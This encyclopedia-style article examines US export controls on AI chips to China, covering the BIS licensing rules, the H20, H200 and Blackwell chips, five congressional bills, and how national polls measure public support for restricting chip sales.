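# Support for and opposition to US export controls on AI chips

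## The rules, the chips and the bills in dispute

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make them. President Joe Biden's administration introduced the main restrictions in October 2022 on national security grounds, and politicians of both parties broadly agreed on them for some years. In 2025, President Donald Trump's second administration began to allow some sales, which Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had pressed for. Members of both parties in Congress have responded with bills to tighten the restrictions again. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) covers the first year of this dispute.

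Voters, senators and companies that support "export controls" may support different policies. The proposals in Congress range from refusing all licences for the best chips to requiring that exporters be able to tell when a chip has been diverted.

### What an AI chip does, and why buyers need so many

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), carries out enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time. The computation in an AI model consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design the leading GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The chips are used both for training, in which developers run vast datasets through a model and adjust its internal numbers, and for inference, in which the finished model produces answers for users.

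Training a large AI model on one chip would take far too long, so developers use many. Meta reported in 2024 that the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A single Nvidia H100, the standard chip of the time, performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second on that work, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s. Inference takes far less computation per answer, but that computation is repeated for every question. Its speed often depends less on how fast a chip does arithmetic than on how fast it can fetch the model's numbers from memory.

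The chips are also scarce. Only a few companies can make them, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes shortages of manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. This scarcity matters politically because a chip that goes to a Chinese buyer may be one an American buyer was waiting for. Khawam notes that China's own manufacturers cannot supply as many chips as its AI companies want.

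### How an export licence works

An export control is a government rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute covering "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules under that act and enforces them.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items that defines AI chips by technical measurements. An exporter compares its chip's figures with the list's thresholds and checks which rules apply to the customer's country. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and states what it wants to ship, how much and to whom. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then refuses the application or grants it, often with conditions.

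The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Officials refuse applications by default under a "presumption of denial" and judge each sale on its merits under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing which chips need a licence. It can also notify a single company that a particular product now requires a licence, with immediate effect.

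The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over many foreign goods that contain US parts or are made with US software and tools. Its rules therefore apply to chips made in Taiwan, and they give the US government some power over foreign makers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML of the Netherlands.

### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: The Biden administration required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and restricted chipmaking equipment as well. Nvidia responded with altered versions of its chips that fell just outside the limits.
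- October 2023: BIS redrew the thresholds around a chip's total computing power and its computing power per unit of area, which brought the altered chips under control. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit beneath the new thresholds.
- January to May 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted the world's countries into three tiers and capped chip exports to most of them. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.
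- April to July 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April. In July it said that it would allow them after all.
- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip but far stronger than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US Treasury.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that their customers screen out the Chinese military, and shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its US sales, a cap that Khawam puts at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice China's expected output for the year.
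- December 2026: The H200 remains open to case-by-case approval. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, which would forbid sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. As of 9 December it was not yet law.

A US export licence does not guarantee a sale. The Chinese government told domestic companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, and when the H200 became available it had large technology firms pause their orders. Khawam writes that by March 2026 the government had given some of these firms conditional approval to buy the H200, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips too.

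### "A generation behind" in numbers

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, and the B200 represents the Blackwell family.

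| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |

The B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of the H200, which is one generation older. The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. A buyer can partly make up the difference by using more chips. About 23 H200s match the computing power of ten B200s, but they need more space, networking and electricity to do the same work.

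The H20 and H200 are closer in memory speed than in processing power. The H20 reads data from memory at more than four-fifths of the H200's speed, so it is better at inference than its processing score suggests. People who call the H20 "weak" are describing its use in training. The H200 was also set to fall further behind the most advanced chips, because Nvidia planned to start shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the second half of 2026.

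### The five bills

An administration can rewrite BIS rules without an act of Congress, as happened in 2025. Each of the five bills would put part of the policy into statute.

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another arms-embargoed country to certify that it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and given those buyers preference. The company would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering foreigners better terms. BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate. The act would stop very few sales if chips were plentiful, but could stop nearly all of them in a shortage. Congress left it out of the final defence bill for 2026.

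The AI OVERWATCH Act sorts chips into two tiers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with four colleagues in April 2026. In that version, the lower tier begins at a total processing performance of 4,800, with separate triggers for density and memory speed. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for a lower-tier chip at least 30 days before approving it, along with a certification that the buyer does not and will not support the Chinese military. BIS would have to refuse every application for upper-tier chips, which begin at 21,000. The H200 falls in the lower tier and the B200 in the upper. The H20 is below the processing threshold, but its memory speed is nearly three times the bill's trigger of 1,400 gigabytes a second, so it would also need review.

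Another clause exists because Nvidia has a history of designing chips to fit under the limits. It would require automatic refusal for any data-centre GPU that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and met the lower processing threshold of 4,800, so a new chip with the H200's performance could not go to China even though the H200 itself might. The bill would also cancel existing licences. But it would loosen the rules for approved American cloud companies, which could install chips without a licence in most countries outside the embargoed group if they kept ownership and control.

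The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The version published in August 2025 would have required "location verification" for exported chips (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The June 2026 text would instead require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the product, and would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Exporters would also have to report signs of diversion. The act would not itself prohibit a sale to any country.

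The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and advanced etching tools. Its Senate sponsors argue that the US restricts these machines more tightly than its allies do, which puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage while China buys elsewhere. Under the committee text of April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the US would try diplomacy first. If allied governments had not adopted equivalent controls within 240 days, or 300 with a waiver, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' machines, for example by restricting the US components inside them. It would also have to require licences for servicing equipment at China's advanced chip factories. The act would expire after five years.

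The Remote Access Security Act addresses the renting of chips over the internet. A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre this way without the chip entering China, and BIS does not regard cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for such access and punish violations. It would not oblige BIS to impose controls, which would depend on a finding of serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

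The defence bill of December 2026 includes versions of the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, says the defence bill softens MATCH and would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

### What "support" can mean

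The GAIN AI and Remote Access bills raise fairly narrow questions about who gets chips first and about renting them. The wider debate involves five positions, and a person can hold one without the others.

A full ban would stop sales of all AI chips to China, including the H20. McGuire supports one, arguing that no conditions on sales to China can be enforced well enough to protect national security. None of the five bills would impose a full ban.

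The upper tier of AI OVERWATCH would ban only the best chips, with automatic refusals starting at a total processing performance of 21,000. The Trump administration's practice is close to this, since the January 2026 rule eased review only for chips below the same figure. The dispute over Blackwell is therefore largely about whether the president should remain free to change that practice.

Congressional review concerns who decides on sales, so somebody might favour it and still approve of most of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) announced a version that lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution. This power is limited because the president can veto the resolution. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s, and Khawam counts roughly 300 attempts to use it,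 none of which stopped a sale. Review does force an administration to defend each licence in front of Congress, and in arms sales the informal consultation beforehand has often mattered more than the vote.

Location checks on chips are compatible with selling more of them. The 2025 Chip Security text says that better detection of smuggling should allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. A vote for the bill is therefore weak evidence that a member of Congress wants to keep the H200 out of China.

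People who support selling chips to China can also support limits on chipmaking equipment. David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, defended the sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build up its own industry. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to keep China from getting the machines it would use to build that industry. People who want a full chip ban will usually want the equipment limits too, because without them Chinese factories could eventually replace the banned chips.

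## What national polls find about selling AI chips to China

Most Americans polled about AI chips favour limits on selling them to China. In the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), 60 to 66 percent of respondents backed each limit they were asked about, while 13 to 31 percent were opposed. A 2026 survey by American Compass, a think tank, also found widespread opposition to exporting advanced chips.

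None of the questions in the table names the H20, the H200 or Blackwell, and none asks about a full ban. Each cell gives three percentages: those who chose the more restrictive answer, those who chose the other answer and those who were unsure. Some cells do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Poll | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, 23 October to 3 November 2025, about 1,250 adults, ±2.8 points | Strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | 65 / 31 / 5 | – | – | – |
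| Same | Keep advanced AI from China's military, or ensure US firms can sell abroad | 55 / 36 / 10 | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, 18 June 2026, 1,023 likely voters, ±3.9 points | AI OVERWATCH Act | 66 / 13 / 21 | 63 / 14 / 23 | 72 / 11 / 16 | 61 / 13 / 26 |
| Same | MATCH Act | 63 / 14 / 23 | 59 / 17 / 24 | 77 / 7 / 16 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Same | Chip Security Act | 60 / 15 / 24 | 57 / 17 / 26 | 68 / 12 / 20 | 54 / 18 / 28 |
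| Same | Restrict chip sales when security requires it, or help US firms sell more | 64 / 25 / 11 | 64 / 24 / 12 | 66 / 25 / 9 | 60 / 26 / 14 |
| Same | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies, or encourage faster innovation | 67 / 21 / 12 | 66 / 19 / 14 | 69 / 21 / 10 | 65 / 24 / 11 |

The table has dashes because the charts in the Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) show only national totals for the two chip questions. The table's evidence of agreement between the parties therefore comes entirely from the second poll.

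### The Reagan Institute survey

The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute has sponsored a regular survey on defence since 2018. *Executive Memorandum* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm conducted together. The firms interviewed 2,507 adults, 984 by telephone and 1,523 online. They called people at random and used this probability sample to adjust the online results. They asked only half of the sample the chip questions. The margin of error for that half is about 2.8 points, so a result of 65 percent means roughly 62 to 68.

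The main question was whether people supported or opposed the government "strictly limiting American companies from selling" the most advanced AI chips to China. Forty percent supported this strongly and 25 percent somewhat. Opponents divided evenly, with 15 percent on each side. (Total opposition is 31 percent in the toplines and 30 in the charts, presumably because of rounding.)

It is unclear which policy those 65 percent supported. The most advanced chips on the market in late 2025 were Blackwells, which the Trump administration has kept from China, so people could have answered "support" whether they were happy with the administration's practice or wanted to stop sales of the H20 as well. The interviews ended about a month before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, so the answers don't measure opinion of that decision.

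The rest of the survey may have raised support somewhat. The interview lasted about 25 minutes and dealt mostly with defence and foreign policy. The question just before the chip question in the questionnaire is about government stakes in companies whose products are "important to national security, like semiconductors", so respondents probably had security in mind. The pollsters did not test a version without the earlier question, so the size of any effect is unknown.

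The same people then had to rank two aims for trade policy on semiconductors. Fifty-five percent gave priority to preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, and 36 percent to ensuring that American companies can sell their technology in other countries. The security side led by 19 points, compared with 34 on the first question. Some people who support strict limits evidently care about sales too, at least when the question mentions them.

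However, respondents' choice between these aims doesn't show whether they support H200 sales. The 55 percent who put the military threat first could include people who approve of the sales because they trust the required military screening, as well as people who want to stop them because they share Chris McGuire's doubts about such conditions.

Anderson and colleagues connect the demand for limits to a belief that China has nearly caught up. In their survey, 30 percent considered the US superior in AI and 29 percent considered China superior. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report whether the people who rated China highly also wanted limits.

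Chip limits were relatively popular in this survey, but not unusually so. About three-quarters of people supported a federal programme to remove Chinese-made networking equipment from American utilities and transport systems, 68 percent supported a major increase in spending on the Golden Dome missile defence system, and 56 percent supported government stakes in security-related companies.

The Reagan foundation, which sponsored the poll, favours a strong military and an active American role abroad. The pollsters' memo lists support for both first among its findings, but it recommends no policy on chip licences. The foundation's outlook may explain why a defence survey covers chips, but the memo gives little reason to suspect a campaign for a particular bill.

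### The AI Policy Institute poll

The AI Policy Institute has a clearer interest in the result. It is a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME, and it conducted this poll itself. In its press release, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), executive director Daniel Colson praises the policy as well as describing the data when he says that voters support "smart export controls".

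The institute recruited 1,023 likely voters through online panels on a single day. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether people had passed attention checks. Panel members are volunteers, so the stated margin of error of 3.9 points holds only if the weighting made the respondents resemble the electorate.

Three of the questions named a bill, summarised it in a sentence and asked for support or opposition, with "not sure" as a third answer. None gave an argument against the bill or mentioned a cost. The summaries also differ from the bills in ways that matter:

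- For the AI OVERWATCH Act, people read that it would "strengthen congressional oversight" of exports of advanced AI chips and technologies to "countries of concern". The summary left out the automatic refusal of licences for the strongest chips, which is the part that would actually stop sales.
- For the MATCH Act, they read that companies in allied countries would have to follow the same rules as American ones on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The summary left out the months of diplomacy that would come first, and any friction with allies that might follow.
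- For the Chip Security Act, they read that exporters would have to "add checks and report signs" that chips were going to banned countries or users. This is a fair summary of a bill that prohibits no sales.

Only the MATCH question mentions China, and it concerns equipment, not chips. So the poll shows that likely voters approve of oversight, of equal rules for allied companies and of catching smugglers. A voter could support all three and still want Nvidia to sell H200s to Alibaba. The 66 percent support for OVERWATCH is good evidence that voters would not punish a member of Congress for supporting more scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that two-thirds of them want the sales to end.

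Republicans were the most supportive party on all three bills, although a Republican president had opened the Chinese market to the H200 five months earlier. The sample had about 340 Republicans and 370 Democrats, so after allowing for the weighting, a gap between the parties needs to be about nine points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was 18 points on MATCH, 11 on Chip Security and a borderline nine on OVERWATCH. The questions did not mention Trump or his decision, so Republicans may not have realised that OVERWATCH would constrain him.

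Democrats and Republicans answered the two questions about priorities in almost the same way. On chips, people chose between "helping American companies sell more technology" and restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security". Restriction won by 64 percent to 25, with the parties two points apart. The phrase "when needed" makes that option easy to accept because it lets each person decide when restriction is needed, so even Nvidia, which sells the chips, could accept it. In the other question, about AI policy in general, people chose between keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and encouraging innovation.

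Even after reading the summary, between 21 and 24 percent of likely voters were unsure about each bill, as were 30 percent of independents on MATCH. Many of those who gave an opinion had probably never heard of the bills before the poll. Their answers show how they react to a one-sentence description, which is useful to a campaign planning its message, but are weak evidence of how firmly they would hold their views after hearing from the other side.

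The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) break the results down by group, and the largest consistent difference is by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 76 percent chose restricting chip sales and 16 percent chose helping companies sell. Among those under 35, the split was 43 to 41, which is a statistical tie because the group had only 336 people. Young people were also less supportive of the bills, with 43 percent supporting the Chip Security Act and 27 percent opposing it.

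Men and women differed mainly in how many had an opinion. Sixty-nine percent of men and 53 percent of women supported the Chip Security Act, but opposition was 15 percent in both groups, and women were twice as likely to be unsure. On the question about restricting chip sales, 64 percent of both men and women chose restriction. So did 66 percent of white voters and 45 percent of Black voters, though the poll included only 207 Black voters.

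### Polls after the Nvidia scandal

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal directly connected to chip exports. According to Newsweek's *Poll of the Day* (2026), he was accused of an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and US intelligence officials believe she was a Chinese spy. The *Financial Times* then reported on 10 November that the Commerce Department had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed. Jensen Huang later returned to the job at Trump's urging, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*.

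YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) covers a survey for *The Economist* from 13 to 16 November, in which 17 percent thought the affair had not compromised national security. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) reports that two weeks later, 19 percent approved of Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement and 60 percent disapproved.

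These figures don't measure support for export controls. A person who believes the affair damaged national security might want Congress to stop chip sales, or might instead want a different chief executive or a new commerce secretary and have no objection to a licensed sale to a Chinese internet company. Newsweek's own vote on whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick should lose his job was open to any reader and did not sample the public, so it doesn't show what the public thinks.

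One poll from this period did concern the sales themselves. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a press release on the progressive news site, appeared on 23 November under a headline announcing that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China. It also announced broad support for investigations of Nvidia, Huang and Trump. The table omits this result because the headline gives neither a percentage nor the wording of the question. People might also support a pause during an investigation because it is a smaller step than a permanent limit.

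### Why the results do not form a trend

Pollsters asked about AI exports before chips became the main subject. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 people, and 63 percent said it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. TIME reported that 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats agreed, and that 14 percent of voters disagreed. That November the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 4,005 adults for TechNet, a technology industry group. Axios reported that 62 percent supported banning exports of AI products to hostile foreign countries.

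In date order, the main results are 63, 62, 65 and 66 percent. These figures are weak evidence that support for controls has been steady or rising slightly over two years, because the questions differed. The first was about models, the second about "AI products" of any kind, the third about the most advanced chips and the fourth about congressional oversight. In the 2024 polls, an industry group and an organisation that wants more caution found nearly the same level of support for a ban, so the sponsors' preferences alone probably do not explain the majorities.

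Small changes in a question can move answers by far more than the few points between these polls. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) gives an example from another subject. In early November 2026, 45 percent of adults in the Reagan Institute's survey approved of US "military actions" against Iran that year. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken during the same days, 26 percent approved of Trump's handling of Iran. The two questions measured different things, and only the second named the president.

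The polls also cover different populations. The Reagan Institute and Morning Consult surveyed adults, while the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll covered likely voters, only 5 percent of whom had not voted in 2024. The AI Policy Institute groups non-voters with the few people who chose minor candidates, and in that group 42 percent supported OVERWATCH and 40 percent were unsure. Support was 74 percent among Trump voters and 62 percent among Harris voters. If the group with non-voters made up a third of the sample, roughly the share of eligible citizens who did not vote in 2024, total support would fall from 66 percent to about 59. This estimate is rough because non-voters who join a panel of likely voters are hardly typical, but the drop would be larger than any change in the series.

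Pollsters also differ in how they treat people without an opinion. Support for strict limits was 65 percent in the Reagan Institute survey, and support for OVERWATCH was 66 percent in the AI Policy Institute poll, but opposition was more than twice as high in the Reagan Institute survey. Only 5 percent were unsure in that survey, against 21 percent on OVERWATCH. The AI Policy Institute listed "not sure" among the answers. The Reagan Institute's toplines print "Don't know" in brackets, which usually marks an answer that telephone interviewers accept but do not offer. Support is therefore about the same in the two polls when unsure respondents are counted, but when they are left out it is 68 percent in the Reagan Institute survey and 84 percent for OVERWATCH.

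Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample more than once. The Reagan Institute is well placed to do this, and its pollsters interviewed another 2,508 adults from 4 to 12 November 2026, but the overview of results in its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) includes nothing on chip sales. The overview does show that support fell within a year for American engagement abroad and for sending military equipment to Taiwan. Support for strict chip limits could also have fallen, or the Nvidia scandal could have raised it. Even a repeat of the 2025 question in that survey would have been hard to interpret, because the report about Megaspeed and the Commerce Department came out during the interviews.

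## How far the answers depend on wording, party and generation

The AI Policy Institute gave voters a short description of each bill and no argument against it. American Compass, which favours a full ban on chip sales to China, asked about the ban itself and gave voters a case for each side. YouGov conducted the American Compass survey from 1 to 5 May 2026, five months after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. It matched and weighted a sample of 1,000 people to resemble registered voters. Fifty-eight percent wanted to sell China no AI chips, 33 percent would sell only older chips and 9 percent would sell the best.

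### A choice between three policies

Respondents first read that the US was "far ahead of China" in the advanced chips used for AI. The argument for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the US a strategic advantage. The argument against was that the US should keep the biggest lead it could, and that China would never let an American company control its market. Respondents then had to choose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting the sale.

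Next they read about a compromise, selling China chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones". The argument for it was that American companies could win in China while the US stayed ahead overall. The argument against it was that China would expand its AI faster and still develop its own chips as quickly as possible. People who had chosen to sell could now pick the best chips or only the less advanced ones, and people who had chosen to prohibit sales could pick the less advanced ones or none. American Compass grouped everyone who picked the less advanced chips together, whatever they had first chosen.

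| Group | Respondents | No sales | Older chips only | Best chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Democrats | – | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Independents | – | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Republicans | – | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2006) | 122 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 236 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 251 | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 348 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
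| Silent generation (1945 or earlier) | 43 | 72% | 25% | 3% |

(For Republicans and the three oldest generations, the last column is what remains after the other two answers.)

The 58 percent picked the restrictive answer both times. American Compass does not report how many people in the middle group started on each side, so the share who chose prohibition at first could be anywhere between 58 and 91 percent.

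The compromise resembles the Trump administration's policy of allowing sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. A third of voters chose the compromise, and well over half wanted something stricter. But the question left out the 25 percent payment to the Treasury, the screening for military customers and the cap on shipments. Some people might have accepted H200 sales with those conditions.

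Far more people agreed on withholding the best chips from China than on a complete ban. Ninety-one percent would withhold the best chips, including 88 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Gen Z. American Compass says in its summary that a majority in every party supported a complete ban, but the Democratic figure is exactly 50 percent. Gen Z preferred the compromise. The margin of error for Gen Z is about nine points even before weighting, so its six-point difference from Millennials could easily be chance. Its 30-point difference from baby boomers is much too large to be chance.

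The wording probably raised support for the ban somewhat. The argument against selling included a rebuttal of the argument for it, and the restrictive argument came last both times. Respondents also had no "not sure" option. If a third of each group had chosen one, support for a full ban would have been about 39 percent, compared with 22 percent for the compromise.

The effect of the opening claim about America's lead is harder to assess. Hearing that the US is far ahead could make a few sales seem harmless or make the lead seem more worth protecting. The claim concerns chips, but many people think the US is behind in AI generally. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent considered China more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent considered the US more advanced.

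### Why people can want more trade and fewer chip sales

Fifty-nine percent of American Compass's respondents thought the close economic relationship with China over the past 25 years had been mostly good for the US. Trump was due to visit Beijing the following week, and 66 percent wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, while only 12 percent wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Even the strongest "China hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, preferred cooperation by 55 percent to 24.

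The 66 percent support for closer ties in the American Compass survey depends a good deal on the wording. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens about two weeks later, 35 percent chose a closer relationship with China, 15 percent a more distant one and 22 percent no change, while 29 percent were unsure. Support for closer ties was about half as high as in the American Compass survey. The share wanting more distance was almost the same, and few Americans wanted the two economies to separate under either wording.

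The same YouGov survey also asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, and whether they should share medical research. Ten percent favoured sharing AI research and 53 percent opposed it, while 39 percent favoured sharing medical research and 31 percent opposed it. Among Democrats, 15 percent favoured sharing AI research and 55 percent favoured sharing medical research. The questions were otherwise identical, so people were evidently reacting to the technology and not just to China.

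American Compass also found that 57 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Gen Z wanted to encourage Chinese companies to build factories in the US, but only 12 percent of each group would sell China the best chips.

Fear of helping China's military may explain part of the difference. Seventy percent of American Compass's respondents agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can help the other. Sixty-four percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Gen Z respondents agreed. People who believe this have reason to doubt that an exporter can sell to a Chinese internet company without helping the military.

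The cost to households probably affects the answers too. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,000 adults each, in March and May. Seventy-six percent thought tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for the cost of living, and 72 percent supported a deal to lower tariffs in exchange for Chinese purchases of American farm products. Yet 69 percent wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. A ban on chip sales doesn't raise household bills as obviously as tariffs do, and none of the chip questions suggested that it would.

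A desire to win an AI race is a weaker explanation. Half of American Compass's respondents thought winning was very or somewhat important, while a quarter said AI is not a race and everyone benefits from progress. More Democrats wanted a full ban (50 percent) than thought winning was important (39 percent). American Compass also asked people who opposed at least some exports to choose the best argument for restrictions. Among those who wanted a full ban, 44 percent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, 17 percent chose the race for AI leadership, and 21 percent thought none of the arguments was good.

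Other questions about American leadership produce very different numbers. Pew found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 percent rated the importance of US leadership at six or more out of ten.

When people have to choose, they also put some other aims ahead of leadership in AI. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters had also supported slowing China's AI development. People can hold both views if they regard AI as dangerous. Supporters of a full chip ban chose that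 danger as their reason more often than any other.

### The gap between the parties

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has asked about high-tech sales repeatedly, so its results can show a trend, although "sensitive high-tech products" covers more than AI chips. The table gives the share of respondents who would prohibit the sales. The figures come from the 2026 surveys and the Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025).

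| Survey | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 78% | 75% | about 83% |
| July 2025 | 68% | 56% | 65% | 83% |
| Spring 2026 | 69% | 61% | 65% | 87% |

In 2024 the parties were about five points apart in their support for prohibition. A year later the gap was 27 points, almost entirely because support had fallen among Democrats, though most of them still favour prohibition.

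Democrats had become less hostile towards China in general. In the July 2025 survey, 66 percent of them favoured friendly cooperation and engagement, up 19 points in a year, compared with 33 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 14 percent of Democrats considered China an enemy, half the share of two years earlier. When the Chicago Council asked people to rate their feelings towards China, the parties were 16 points apart, the largest gap in half a century, according to The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens*.

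Some of this partisan division dates back to at least 2021. *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy* (Kafura and Smeltz 2021) found that 67 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats considered limiting China's influence a very important goal. Democrats' support for technology restrictions nevertheless remained high until 2024.

The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats accepted competition with China under Biden but are less comfortable with Trump's version of it. It also points to Trump's tariffs, which made many people reconsider restricting trade, and to Democrats' greater concern with problems at home. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, Democrats' support for technology restrictions depends partly on who is president, and it might recover under a Democrat.

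YouGov found that 23 percent of people under 30 would let American companies share AI research with Chinese ones, compared with 5 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young people also care less about American leadership in AI, which 26 percent of those under 30 told Pew was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of the oldest group. These surveys can't show whether young people will become warier of China as they age, so it is unclear whether the age gap will last.

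### Whether Republican voters followed Trump

Republican support for restrictions did not fall after Trump allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in December, though a fall would be expected if Republican voters took their views on chip exports from him. In the Chicago Council's surveys, Republican support for prohibiting high-tech sales went from 83 percent in July 2025 to 87 percent the following spring. If about a third of each sample was Republican, the four-point rise is within sampling error, but a large fall would have shown up. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and other Republicans both favoured prohibition. Republicans were also the party most in favour of a full ban in the American Compass survey.

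YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) gives a different impression. It asked 1,140 adult citizens from 20 to 25 May 2025 about "ending limits on where American AI chips can be sold around the world". The Trump administration had just announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule. Overall, 30 percent supported ending the limits, 37 percent opposed it and 34 percent were unsure. Republicans supported it by 35 to 33 percent, while Democrats opposed it by 46 to 29. Trump voters supported it by 38 to 29.

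On this question Democrats were more restrictive than Republicans, the reverse of the pattern in questions about China. The question did not mention China, and respondents could have taken it to be about selling chips to a country such as France. It did not mention Trump either, but it appeared in a list with other recent policies of his administration, such as lifting sanctions on Syria. Republicans may have been less restrictive because they did not think of China or because they recognised the policy as Trump's, but the survey results don't show which.

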